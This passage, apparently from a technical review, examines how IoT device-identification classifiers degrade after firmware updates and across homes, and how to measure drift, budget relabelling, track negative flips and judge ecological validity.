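| A, updated | 0.96 | 0.71 | −0.25 |
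| B, held back | 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Difference (A − B) | | | −0.22 |

Looking at camera A alone, the team would blame the update for a loss of 0.25. Camera B lost 0.03 in the same weeks without an update, so the update accounts for 0.22. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It rests on several assumptions:

- Without the update, A's recall would also have fallen by 0.03. The team can check this by comparing the cameras over several earlier months, when the gap between them should have stayed about the same.
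- The cameras did similar work. If A watches a busy street and B an empty hallway, a change in the weather or the traffic may affect only A.
- Nothing else happened to A alone. Installing an update usually restarts a device, and a restart was enough to ruin the radio classifiers, so the team should restart B at the same time.
- The update to A did not affect B. If the maker changed its servers for all cameras when it released the firmware, B's traffic would change too, and the comparison would understate the effect of the release.
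- B stayed on the old version. Some devices update themselves, so the version log has to confirm this.
- The difference is too large to be chance. With 1,000 independent flows behind each of the four recall figures, the margin of error on 0.22 is about 0.04 either way. With 100 flows it is about 0.12. Near-copies among the flows make the real margin wider.

The team can strengthen the result by updating camera B a month later. If B's recall then also drops by about 0.2, a coincidence is unlikely. The Grampian mammography machines were upgraded on different dates, which happened to provide this kind of evidence. The Dropcam had no second unit for comparison, so its firmware upgrade could only be inferred from timing and packet rates.

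A pair of cameras gives only one comparison, so the result applies to one model, one update and one classifier. A laboratory that wants a general figure needs pairs of cameras from many models.

### Measuring change in the inputs

A team without a spare device can compare the traffic from before and after the fall, feature by feature. The population stability index from the year-long test does this with the share of flows in each bin, or range of values:

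PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of training flows in bin i, qᵢ is the share of later flows in the same bin, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose half of a device's training flows had small packets and half had large ones, and the shares later became 70% and 30%. The small bin contributes (0.5 − 0.7) × ln(0.5/0.7), or 0.067, and the large bin contributes (0.5 − 0.3) × ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.102, so the index is 0.17.

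Maali and colleagues call values below 0.1 negligible and values from 0.1 to 0.25 slight, and they set the cut-off for a major shift at 0.30. The example is therefore a slight shift. The cut-offs are conventions and do not come from any measured effect on accuracy. The table shows some index values from their study beside the scores of two random forests.

| Forest's main features | Test data | Index | AUCPR, start → test |
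|---|---|---|---|
| Ports, domains, ciphers, timing | Three months later | Below 0.001 | 0.87 → 0.80 |
| Ports, domains, ciphers, timing | Six months later | Above 0.35 | 0.87 → 0.29 |
| Bytes sent | Six months later | Below 0.25 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Bytes sent | Active use only | 0.15 for one feature | 0.89 → 0.58 |

The index rose when the first forest collapsed, but it never reached the "major" range for the forest in the last two rows, which lost 25 and 31 points. Someone who waited for a value of 0.30 would have missed both losses.

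The choice of bins can hide or exaggerate a change. After its update, the HS110 plug's encrypted packets shrank from 172 bytes to 130. If one bin covers 100 to 200 bytes, every packet stays in that bin and the index is zero. If the new packets fall into a bin that was empty in training, the formula divides by zero, so analysts usually replace the zero share with a small number. For a share that rises from zero to 20%, a placeholder of 0.001 adds 1.05 to the index, and a placeholder of 0.0001 adds 1.52. Firmware updates often make a device send values it never sent before, so this arbitrary choice often affects the index when an investigator is looking for the effects of an update.

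Pooling devices can also hide a change. Suppose a plug sends 2% of a home's flows, all of them small, and an update makes them all large. The home's split between small and large flows might move from 50/50 to 48/52, which gives an index of only 0.0016 even though every flow from the plug has changed size. Calculating the index separately for each device is safer. Maali and colleagues did this when they compared idle and active traffic with a mixture of the two, and found values of 0.34 for a Google Home Mini and 3.09 for a TP-Link plug.

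The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples without sorting their values into bins. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the share of training flows and the share of later flows at or below any one value. If 50% of training flows and 52% of later flows have packets of at most 150 bytes, and the shares differ by less at every other size, D is 0.02. The test also gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution.

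The p-value depends heavily on the number of flows. The table keeps D at 0.02 and changes only the sample size.

| Flows in each sample | p-value for D = 0.02 | Smallest D with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | Below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.006 |

With 100,000 flows, a difference of less than one percentage point is statistically significant, although it would hardly affect most classifiers. Traffic from any two weeks will differ by that much. Repeated flows make this worse, because the test counts each copy as new evidence. Azizi's data have 21 device types and 22 features, so testing all 462 combinations each week at the 5% level would also produce about 23 false alarms a week even if nothing had changed.

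Small samples can hide a real change. Maali and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as a sign that the difference is negligible, but with 100 flows in each sample, even a gap D of 0.15 gives a p-value of about 0.21. An investigator should therefore report D itself and compare it with the usual D between two ordinary weeks from the training period.

Neither measure can replace labelled test data. For the best forest that Maali and colleagues built themselves, the index stayed below 0.01 and the p-values above 0.05 in six tests, even though its scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.42.

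### Which features the classifier relies on

Investigators often find which features a classifier relies on by shuffling the values of one feature among the test flows and measuring how far the score drops. Maali and colleagues did this for the forest whose score collapsed after six months and found that destination port mattered most across their seven test periods. A change in port numbers is unlikely to have caused the collapse for TP-Link devices, which used port 9999 throughout. Because the published figures are medians over all seven periods, they can't explain a collapse that began in one of them. An investigator should repeat the shuffling separately for the periods before and after the fall.

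Correlated features can mislead this test. In the forest that used bytes sent, the total and the mean number of bytes per minute carried the same information. The total ranked above the mean when Maali and colleagues shuffled all the features together, but below it when they shuffled one at a time. If a forest can get the same information from another feature, shuffling only one of them has little effect on its performance, so both may look unimportant. Shuffling such features as a group avoids this.

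### Tracing single errors to features

These methods describe whole samples of traffic. Azizi and colleagues built a detector that examines one flow at a time and lists the features that look wrong. It has three steps:

1. For every device type and every feature, it estimates a density, a smooth curve that is high where training values were common and low where they were rare. For the HomePod, one curve covers the average gap between packets, another the largest packet, and so on.
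2. It sets a threshold on each curve so that the values below the threshold hold at most a chosen share of the probability, ε. The usual setting is 1%.
3. When the forest names a device for a new flow, the detector compares each of the flow's 22 features with the curves for that device. It flags the flow if any feature falls below its threshold.

A density can have several peaks, so the detector can flag a value between two common ones, which a check of the minimum and maximum would accept. For the HomePod's packet gaps, ordinary bell-shaped curves put 24% of the probability on negative times, which are impossible. Azizi and colleagues solved this by fitting the curves to the logarithms of the values and treating zeros separately.

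In one example, the forest labelled a flow from a Sony speaker as a HomePod's. The flow matched the HomePod on 21 features, and only the variation in the gaps between packets showed that it came from another device. Averaging over all the features would probably have hidden the error.

The detector ran on two years of traffic without any update to it or to the forest. The table shows how many of the forest's errors it flagged and its specificity, the share of correctly classified flows it did not flag. Both figures are averages over device types and weeks.

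| ε | Errors flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 65% | 0.58 |
| 1% | 77% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.26 |

At the usual setting, the detector caught 77% of errors but also flagged about half of the correct answers. If the forest misclassified 100 of 1,000 flows, the detector would flag 77 of those errors and about 459 of the 900 correct flows, so only about one flag in seven would point to an error. Like the stability benchmark, the detector checks each feature separately, so it can't detect an unusual combination of values that are each normal.

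The detector's design accounts for some of the false flags. Each feature may flag up to 1% of ordinary flows, so 22 features may flag up to 22%. But most of the false flags have another cause. At ε = 0.1%, the design allows at most about 2%, yet the detector flagged 42% of correct answers. Specificity also fell, from an average of 0.71 in the first six months to 0.49 over the whole two years. The devices had begun to behave in ways absent from the training data, although the forest still identified them correctly.

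Changes in the inputs therefore do not always cause wrong answers. A feature that shifted in the same month as the score is a possible cause, but many features may have shifted that month without doing harm. Seeing the same features flagged repeatedly is a better clue than the number flagged. Azizi and colleagues found that the number of flagged features did not distinguish errors from correct answers, but that the combinations of flagged features were more consistent among errors. They use the share of flagged flows mainly to decide how much new traffic to label.

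Azizi and colleagues use the Wansview camera as their main example of a diagnosis. Packet sizes distinguished the camera's flows that the forest misclassified as a HomePod's, and byte counts distinguished those that it later misclassified as an Echo Dot's. They conclude that the camera's behaviour changed in different ways at different times.

The evidence is also consistent with a single change in the camera's behaviour. The detector compares each flow with the curves of the device that the forest predicted, so it compared the camera's flows with the HomePod's curves in one case and the Echo Dot's in the other. Suppose the camera always sent packets of 900 bytes after the change. If the HomePod never sends packets that large but the Echo Dot does, the detector will flag packet size only when the forest predicts the HomePod. In a test bed, where the true device is known, the investigator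 can settle the question by comparing the new flows with the camera's own old curves.

### Alarms from many homes at once

An internet provider can compare devices across homes, though it can't keep a duplicate of every customer's camera on the old firmware. Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *DÏoT* for a system that detects infected devices. The system learns the normal packet sequences of each device type from many homes, and the router raises an alarm when the system rates more than half of 250 consecutive packets as improbable. A firmware update can set off the same alarm. If many homes report alarms for the same device type within a short time, Nguyen and colleagues would take this as a sign of an update, cancel the alarms, and let the system learn the new behaviour.

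A fast-spreading infection also produces alarms from many homes at once, and if the system treated the infection as an update, it would learn to accept infected devices as normal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that a human expert confirm each cancellation, which they expect to be little work because updates are fairly rare. They did not test this proposal, and their trial under household conditions covered 14 devices for one week, which is too short to include more than an update or two.

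The expert may find it hard to tell an infection from a small change in firmware, because the two could look much alike while an infected device is only waiting for orders. In that phase, devices infected with Mirai, the malware used in the tests, sent about one packet every 20 seconds, and the system detected the infection in a third of cases. While searching for new victims, they sent more than 700 packets a second, which no ordinary update would cause.

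Judging whether an unusual number of homes raised alarms on the same day also requires a baseline. If 10,000 homes own the same plug and each raises a false alarm once every 30 days, about 333 homes will raise one on an ordinary day, give or take 40. A day with 350 alarms is therefore within normal variation, but a day with 600 needs an explanation. If the maker sends an update to a few homes at a time, the alarms it causes will be spread over weeks, and the daily count may never rise noticeably above the baseline.

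An outage or a change on the maker's servers can also set off alarms in many homes on the same day. Firmware versions, if the provider has them, can help to distinguish these causes from a firmware update. After an update, alarms should come only from homes that installed it. After a change on the servers, they should come from homes on both the old and new versions.

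## Testing the classifier together with its updates

Over two years, most operators will label some new traffic and retrain their classifier. Testing a frozen classifier shows how long it can go without retraining, but not how well it would perform with regular updates. It can also favour the wrong classifier, because one that loses accuracy quickly but learns a new pattern from ten examples may suit an operator better than one that loses accuracy slowly but needs a thousand. A test should therefore score the classifier together with its maintenance plan, which sets how much new traffic to label, which flows to choose, when to retrain and on what data.

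### The retraining loop

Azizi and colleagues tested several plans by replaying their two years of recorded traffic one week at a time:

1. Score the current classifier on the next week's flows.
2. Choose a share of those flows and label them.
3. Add them to the training set, which keeps everything from earlier weeks.
4. Retrain the classifier, and the drift detector too if the plan uses one.
5. Move on to the following week.

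Each flow is used for testing before it can be used for training, so the split stays in time order. This gives a score for each week and a count of the labels the update plan used.

The researcher needs the true label of every flow to calculate those scores, even if the plan may use only a few. On a test bed these labels take no extra work, but an operator has to estimate the score from the flows it has labelled. A random sample gives a fair estimate if the operator scores the classifier on it before retraining. A sample of suspicious flows gives a biased estimate, because the classifier gets those wrong more often.

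### Which flows to label

Labelling everything set the upper limit. It almost completely removed the decline, at a cost of about 33,000 labels a week.

The obvious way to reduce labelling is to label only the flows that the drift detector flags. Azizi and colleagues compared this with labelling the same number of flows each week, chosen uniformly at random.

| Flows labelled | Share of all flows | Labels a week | Average weekly macro F1 |
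|---|---|---|---|
| Those the detector flagged | 2.66% | About 870 | 0.917 |
| A uniform sample of matching size | 10.15% | About 3,300 | 0.965 |

Uniform sampling scored higher than sampling only flagged flows, but it used almost four times as many labels. The results diverged because each plan also retrained the detector. The detector trained on its own flagged flows soon classified them as normal and flagged fewer each week, while the one trained on uniform samples kept flagging many. Azizi and colleagues compared two detectors after a single update, one trained only on flagged flows and the other on all flows. The two detectors' outputs matched on about 95% of the flows that either flagged. The gap between the plans only appeared over many weeks, so a short test would have missed it.

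Some evidence suggests that the choice of flows mattered as well as the number. In the week when F1 for the Google Nest Mini collapsed, the flagged flows came from only part of the speaker's new behaviour, while a uniform sample covered much more of it. But Azizi and colleagues did not report uniform sampling at 2.66%, which would have separated the two effects.

### Thirty-three labels a week

Comparing plans is fairer when they all have the same labelling limit. Azizi and colleagues tried six plans, each limited to labelling 0.1% of flows, or about 33 a week. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs with different random samples. The two plans that pick the flows the classifier is least confident about have no ± figures because they involve no random sampling.

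| Plan | Share labelled | Labels a week | Average weekly macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample at the full 0.1% | 0.100% | 33 | 0.8970 ± 0.0042 |
| Uniform sample, rate guided by the drift detector | 0.083% | 27 | 0.8934 ± 0.0049 |
| Uniform sample, rate guided by the forest's confidence | 0.087% | 28 | 0.8942 ± 0.0039 |
| Uniform sample, rate drawn at random each week | 0.050% | 16 | 0.8797 ± 0.0067 |
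| Least confident flows | 0.100% | 33 | 0.8845 |
| Least confident flows in each predicted class | 0.123% | 40 | 0.8905 |

The most useful result is that uniform sampling lost only about 0.07 of macro F1 (0.965 to 0.897) with a hundredth of the labels.

The first three plans are nearly tied. The drift-guided rate scored 0.0036 below full-rate sampling, less than one standard deviation of either, and used about six fewer labels a week. With the same number of labels, choosing the least confident flows scored 0.0125 below uniform sampling, or about three standard deviations. Low confidence is therefore a poor guide to which flows to label, at least for this forest.

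It is less clear that the drift detector is a good guide to how many flows to label. Azizi and colleagues compare it with the plan whose weekly rate was random. The detector scored 0.0137 higher but used 65% more labels. A straight line between the two other uniform plans (0.050% and 0.100%) gives about 0.891 at the detector's rate of 0.083%, half a standard deviation below the detector's 0.893. The comparison does not include a plan with a constant rate of 0.083%, which would settle the question.

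The plan's method for setting its labelling rate also has a weakness. Each week it divides the number of flagged flows by the highest weekly count so far, then multiplies the result by the 0.1% cap. If the detector flags 12,000 flows and the highest count is 16,000, the plan labels 0.075% of the week's traffic. The first week always gets the full 0.1% because its count is the highest so far. If a recorder fault made most of one week's flows look strange, that week's high count would lower the rate in every later week.

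The standard deviations also measure only the variation from the random choice of flows. All ten runs replayed the same traffic, so the plans might rank differently on other traffic.

A small uniform sample can also miss devices that send little traffic. If a bathroom scale sends 30 flows a week, a 0.1% sample will include one of its flows about every eight months. The last plan in the table labelled at least one flow for every device type the forest predicted that week, but it exceeded the budget and still scored no higher than uniform sampling.

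### Alternatives to new labels

An operator could also keep several trained classifiers and choose among them. Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues, in *Dynamic Inference from IoT Traffic Flows under Concept Drifts*, tested this on their 12 homes. They trained a forest on each of five homes and a "global" forest on all five, then identified devices in the other seven. They did this ten times with different sets of five homes.

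The global forest averaged 0.818 accuracy. Choosing the best of the six forests for each home every day raised this to 0.826, but that choice required the true labels. A method for homes without labels chose the forest whose confidence scores in the new home were distributed most like its scores in training. The best version of this method reached 94% of the accuracy of the ideal daily choice, or about 0.78, while picking a forest at random reached 92.5%. Using the global forest every day would have been more accurate than either.

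The 20% improvement that Pashamokhtari and colleagues report is the share of days on which a single-home forest was the ideal choice, not a rise in accuracy. In their earlier paper on the same data, they accepted that the global forest is easier to build and nearly as good at this scale, but expected selection to be worthwhile across thousands of homes. At any scale, stored classifiers can recognise only behaviour already recorded, so they would miss any new behaviour introduced by next year's firmware.

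Another approach is to use features that change slowly. Aqil (2024), in *Improved temporal IoT device identification using robust statistical features*, used seven features based on payload length, the amount of data each packet carries. Aqil trained a random forest on the first week of each of two datasets and compared it with a forest using the flow features of Kolcun and colleagues. One dataset was a public collection from the University of New South Wales, and the other came from Aqil's own laboratory and had only five devices.

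| Dataset | Features | Week 1 | Week 2 | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 8 weeks | Payload length | 89.1% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Public, 8 weeks | Flow | 82.4% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Five devices, 6 weeks | Payload length | 99.5% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| Five devices, 6 weeks | Flow | 99.8% | 96.5% | 78.9% |

The decline is better measured from week 2, because the training data came from week 1. Over the next six weeks, both forests lost about 1.5 points on the public data. The forest with payload features was more accurate throughout, but it did not decline more slowly. On the five devices, it lost 6 points while the other forest lost nearly 18. Even there, it recognised only 64% of the smart plug's traffic in the last week and most often mistook the rest for an air purifier's. Two months is also too short to show whether payload features would prevent the kind of collapse that Maali and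 colleagues saw after three months.

A service, meaning a protocol and port such as TCP port 443 for encrypted web traffic, is coarser still. In their study of backend services, Azizi and colleagues listed the services each device regularly used and measured how often it used them. To identify a device, they ruled out every type whose list did not fit the observed traffic, then picked the type with the closest usage pattern from the rest. The best macro F1 was 0.941 for 18 device types over 2020, and 0.734 on the larger 2022 collection, where the test covered six months.

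Those are the best scores from eight combinations of window lengths, selected using the test data. The worst were 0.893 and 0.691. More importantly, the 0.734 excludes four of the 52 types because their services had changed. Apple devices had begun to send domain lookups over an encrypted connection on a new port, and a JVCKENWOOD camera had started using port 443. The first step wrongly ruled out the Apple HomePod mini every time, and the other three in about half of cases. If all four had scored zero, macro F1 over the 52 types would have been about 0.68. Azizi and colleagues excluded them to see how well services tell devices apart when behaviour is stable, which is reasonable, but an operator needs the score with them included.

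The method also needs up to a day of traffic from each device and a way to tell which traffic belongs to which device. A provider that sees only a home's combined traffic would have no way to tell.

### Late labels, wrong labels and forgetting

The loop assumes that the labels for one week are ready before the next begins. If a device changes in week 10, the classifier does badly that week, and the retrained version can recover in week 11. If labels take four weeks to arrive, the first version trained on the device's new behaviour runs in week 15, so the classifier does badly for five weeks. A test can include this delay by holding back each week's labels for as long as they would take to arrive in practice.

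Wrong labels do more lasting damage, because they stay in a training set that keeps all its data. The risk is greatest if the labels come from the classifier itself or from a person who tends to accept its suggestions. Once Nest Mini flows had begun to look like a HomePod's, such labels would have trained the next version to classify them as HomePod flows. A team can measure the effect on a test bed by changing, say, 5% of the new labels to the classifier's own answers and running the update loop again.

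Keeping all the old flows in the training set can also stop the forest from learning a device's new behaviour. The initial set had about 260,000 flows, and 33 labels a week add only about 3,400 in two years. A few new flows are enough if the device moves to feature values that no other device uses, but if the training set already has a thousand HomePod flows at those values, ten new flows will be too few to change the forest's prediction.

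The opposite plan, retraining only on recent data, causes the classifier to forget older patterns. APNIC's *Reliable IoT network traffic inference* (2025), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a classifier trained on a year of traffic from four devices and run until December 2023. In November 2022 the largest packets of one device moved into a range the classifier had linked to another device, and accuracy fell. By October 2023 the packet sizes had moved back towards their old values and accuracy had recovered. If an operator had retrained every month on the latest three months of traffic, the old behaviour would have dropped out of the training data by about February 2023, some eight months before it returned.

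Azizi and colleagues kept all their labelled data to study labelling separately from the retraining method, so their results do not show how much worse the classifier would perform if older data were discarded. A researcher can measure this by running the same loop once with the full history and once with a moving window of a few months.

### When an update makes some answers worse

An update can raise the average score and still break answers that used to be right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of test examples that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong:

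NFR = (number right before and wrong after) / N

The negative flip rate is the share of all test examples that the old version classified correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose an update tested on 1,000 flows breaks 40 and fixes 70. Accuracy rises by three points, and the negative flip rate is 4%. Another update might break 200 flows and fix 230, which gives the same three-point gain but a negative flip rate of 20%. Some researchers divide by the number of examples the old version got right, which gives a higher rate, so a report should state which denominator it uses.

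Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured these flips in malware detectors. Antivirus companies see hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, so retraining on everything soon becomes impractical. They therefore studied methods that update a detector with little or no access to old data. After an update, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had caught before. This happened even when the methods prevented forgetting, because forgetting is a fall in average performance, and gains on some samples can hide losses on others.

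They added a penalty during training whenever the new version's output moved away from the old one's, with extra weight on samples the old version had got right. This cut the flips by up to half and in most cases kept detection competitive. The drawback for devices that change their behaviour is that the penalty also holds the classifier to old answers that may no longer be correct.

Flips are hard to predict without labels. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in updates of language models, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's output. The best sign depended on the task and the update. On one set of programming problems, the older version had solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the update, and each of the five updates broke 10 to 17 of those.

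### Two versions of one mammography reader

The clearest comparison of two versions of a product comes from the Norwegian breast screening programme. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial AI system that reads mammograms, on the same 117,709 examinations from 2009 to 2018. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed in the two years after a screening that did not detect them.

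| Measure | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all cancers | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Examinations scored 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Cancers found at screening and scored 10 (of 737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers scored 10 (of 200) | 90 | 89 |
| Radiologists' false alarms scored 10 (of 3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better by AUROC and by cancers found at screening, but it also gave the top score of 10 to 24% more of the women whom radiologists had called back and found to be healthy. A clinic that recalled women who scored 10 might therefore find more cancers and call back more healthy women.

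The old version gave a score of 10 to 90 of the 200 interval cancers and the new version gave that score to 89, but the two sets differed. The new version raised 23 cancers to a score of 10 and lowered 24 that used to have it, which is more than a quarter of the interval cancers that the old version had scored 10. Both radiologists had read 20 of those 24 as normal, so a human reader would probably not have made up for the loss. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it.

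Larsen and colleagues used old examinations, and neither score influenced any woman's care, so the effect on actual recalls is unknown. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine. The upgrade in Grampian showed that a change in the machine can matter a lot, so a clinic with other equipment would need to run both versions on its own images before switching.

An operator of a device classifier can do the same before each retrained version goes live. The operator needs a fixed set of labelled flows that is never used for training, with enough flows from each device type to score it separately. The set should include traffic from old firmware as well as new, because many homes will not have installed the update. The operator can then set a limit, for example that no device may lose more than five points of F1, and keep the old version if the new one exceeds it. Retraining twice on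 the same data with different random seeds shows how many flips happen by chance, which helps the operator choose the limit.

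## Comparing test conditions with real use

Testing a retrained classifier on a fixed set of labelled flows shows how it handles similar traffic, but other people's homes may produce different traffic. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about a similar gap between their laboratories and daily life, mostly under the name "ecological validity".

### What ecological validity first meant

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term “ecological validity”. According to *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, he meant the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object behind it, which is a narrower idea than realism. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of judging a person's age from cues such as wrinkles. The ecological validity of wrinkles is their correlation with true age. How much the observer relies on wrinkles is a separate quantity,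 so people can rely heavily on a poor cue.

A device classifier infers a device's identity from features that correlate with it more or less reliably. A forest may rely on a feature that helps identify the plug in the laboratory but is uninformative in a home.

According to *Keep it real*, Brunswik also saw a double standard in how psychologists designed experiments. They sampled people so that they could generalise to a population, but they picked the tasks and stimuli by hand. He wanted them to sample situations too, and to keep the variables in the combinations found in life. Counted this way, a study of 90 devices in two laboratories samples two situations, and the study of 12 homes samples 12.

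The everyday meaning of ecological validity, a match between test conditions and conditions of use, came later, and accounts differ on who introduced it. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* credits James Gibson, another psychologist of vision. *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”* credits Martin Orne, and defends both uses of the term on the grounds that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment.

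Critics find the everyday meaning of ecological validity too loose. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* points out that definitions vary between researchers and branches of psychology, so a reader often can't tell what a claim of ecological validity means. "Real-world" is also vague unless the researcher names the conditions. A flat that is empty all day and a house with three children are both real homes, but a classifier might work in only one of them.

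Seven main conditions can differ between device identification tests and real use: time, place, user activity, unknown classes, class proportions, input quality and the consequences of errors. In one test where only time changed, a forest classifier's score fell from 0.87 to 0.29 in six months. There is less evidence on the other six conditions, and much of it comes from tests that changed several at once.

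### User activity

Maali and colleagues trained each rebuilt method on a mixture of idle and active traffic and then varied the test data. The table shows AUCPR for tests that varied the activity, place or sampling.

| Main features (method) | Start | Idle | Active | Mixed | US to UK | UK to US | One packet in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow size, flags, ports, address (LightGBM) | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
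| Packet and byte counts (LightGBM) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.50 | – |
| Ports, domains, ciphers, timing (random forest) | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Bytes sent (random forest) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.34 | – |
| Domain lookups (TF-IDF) | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | – |
| Four neural networks | 0.67–0.78 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 (two networks) |

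All four tree-based methods did much worse on idle or active traffic alone than on a mixture of the two. Devices behave differently in use. An Amazon Echo Show, for example, sent about two packets a second when idle and five when active, and it contacted Amazon's music and video servers only when someone was using it.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A classifier's score on a mixed test set is usually near its scores on the two parts, yet the forest in the third row scored 0.86 on the mixture, 0.49 on idle traffic and 0.27 on active traffic. The test sets may have contained different devices in different shares, or the mixed set may have held more near-copies of training flows. The active and idle recordings also differ in site and date, which may partly explain the 0.27 score.

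The forests that Maali and colleagues built themselves show that doing well under one condition is no guarantee for another.

| Features in the forest | Idle | Active | UK to US | After one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Seven of the ten | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Destination port, variety of domains, sleep time | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Of the three versions, the ten-feature forest performed best when moved to another country and worst on devices in use. A paper that tested only one of these conditions could have recommended any of the three.

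### Another laboratory, another home

To test the effect of location, Maali and colleagues trained on idle traffic from one country and tested on idle traffic from the other, using device models present in both laboratories. The tree-based methods' scores fell from between 0.87 and 0.90 to between 0.26 and 0.64. The starting scores came from mixed traffic in both laboratories, so the fall combines a change of place with a change of activity. Compared with the idle column, which is a fairer baseline, the forest in the third row did no worse (0.49 before, 0.50 and 0.64 after), while the first LightGBM classifier lost about half its score.

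The neural networks scored exactly 0.20 in both directions, which is what random ranking would give with five devices of equal weight. If the test did cover about five devices, LightGBM's 0.26 and 0.27 are barely better than guessing. Maali and colleagues report that moving between countries reduced performance by 7.5% to 74%, but the upper figure comes from networks that were already at the level of guessing on traffic from both laboratories.

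Proposed reasons for the difference between countries include looser American privacy law and manufacturers' habit of trying out updates in the US. Devices in the American laboratory looked up one Amazon domain 442 times a day, compared with 180 in Britain. The test can't separate the effect of privacy law from other causes. The American laboratory also had five times as many devices, some of which may communicate with each other.

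Homes in the same country differ too. Pashamokhtari and colleagues tested each of their 12 home-specific forests on every home. In home 4, the home's own forest reached an accuracy of 0.87, while the best of the other eleven reached 0.72. But in home 5, eight forests from other homes beat the home's own. Some homes were easy for every forest, which suggests that accuracy depends partly on the home being tested, not only on how much it differs from the training data. Device settings are one likely cause, since a camera set to high resolution sends far more data than the same camera set to low.

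Training on several homes helped, but accuracy depended on which homes were used. The global forest, trained on five homes at a time, had an accuracy of about 0.77 in two of its ten runs and above 0.82 in at least six.

### Features that survive the move

*GeMID* (Kostas, Kostas and colleagues, 2024) looked for features that would work on a network other than the one they came from. The researchers started with 332 packet-header fields and trained a decision tree on each field alone. They scored each tree within one recording, across recordings from the same collection, and across two collections that the University of New South Wales made in 2016 and 2018. Many fields scored much better within a recording than in the other two tests. This comes close to measuring ecological validity in Brunswik's sense, because it measures how well a single cue indicates the device in a different environment.

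Forty-six fields passed, and a search for good combinations reduced the number further. Kostas and colleagues then trained random forests on a third collection, from laboratories in the UK and the US, which they had not used to choose the features. They compared GeMID with three other ways of describing traffic. IoTDevID, their earlier method, also reads packet headers. Kitsune computes statistics over sliding time windows, and CICFlowMeter computes them over flows. The table shows mean F1.

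| Method | Random split of one recording | Same laboratory, traffic rerouted | Other laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeMID | 0.961 | 0.882 | 0.776 |
| IoTDevID | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| Kitsune | 0.925 | 0.712 | 0.461 |
| CICFlowMeter | 0.879 | 0.605 | 0.486 |

In the middle column, one of the two sets of traffic passed through an encrypted link to the other country, while the devices and the room stayed the same. GeMID's score fell by 0.08 in that test and by another 0.11 in the other laboratory. Kitsune ranked second on the random split and last in the other laboratory.

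Kostas and colleagues conclude that flow and window statistics are unsuitable because they reflect the network as much as the device. The result supports avoiding these two tools, but it is weaker evidence against flow features in general, since CICFlowMeter had known faults and some methods label single packets while others label whole flows. GeMID also kept TCP sequence numbers, a known source of leakage. Kostas and colleagues argue that these numbers are harmless, and can even help, when the training and test data come from separate recordings.

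The two studies also disagree about idle traffic. Kostas and colleagues left it out because active traffic had worked better for them, whereas Maali and colleagues recommend training on it because devices are idle most of the time. An operator should test on both idle and active traffic.

### Class shares

GeMID's scores varied widely between devices, which its averages don't show. A Ring doorbell scored above 0.99 in all eight tests between laboratories, while an Amazon Echo Dot scored between 0.05 and 0.58, mostly because the classifier confused it with other Echo models.

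The strangest case is a sous-vide cooker. It scored above 0.98 whenever the test data came from the UK and between 0.09 and 0.42 whenever they came from the US. Kostas and colleagues blame a lack of data, since the cooker had only 70 examples in the US and 15,000 in the UK. But the forests trained on the 70 examples were the ones that did well. A change in class shares explains the pattern better. Suppose a classifier finds every example of the cooker in both places and also gives its name to 200 examples from other devices:

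| Test site | Cooker's examples | Wrongly named as the cooker | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 15,000 | 200 | 98.7% | 0.99 |
| US | 70 | 200 | 25.9% | 0.41 |

The classifier is equally good in both rows. A household that cooks this way once a month is closer to the American row, so the British score would mislead its internet provider.

### Devices the classifier has never met

Most classifiers must choose one of the labels they learned, so one trained only on plugs and cameras will label a phone's traffic as a plug or a camera. According to *What's on My Network?* (2025), most device identification methods assume a complete list of known devices, an assumption that real networks constantly violate.

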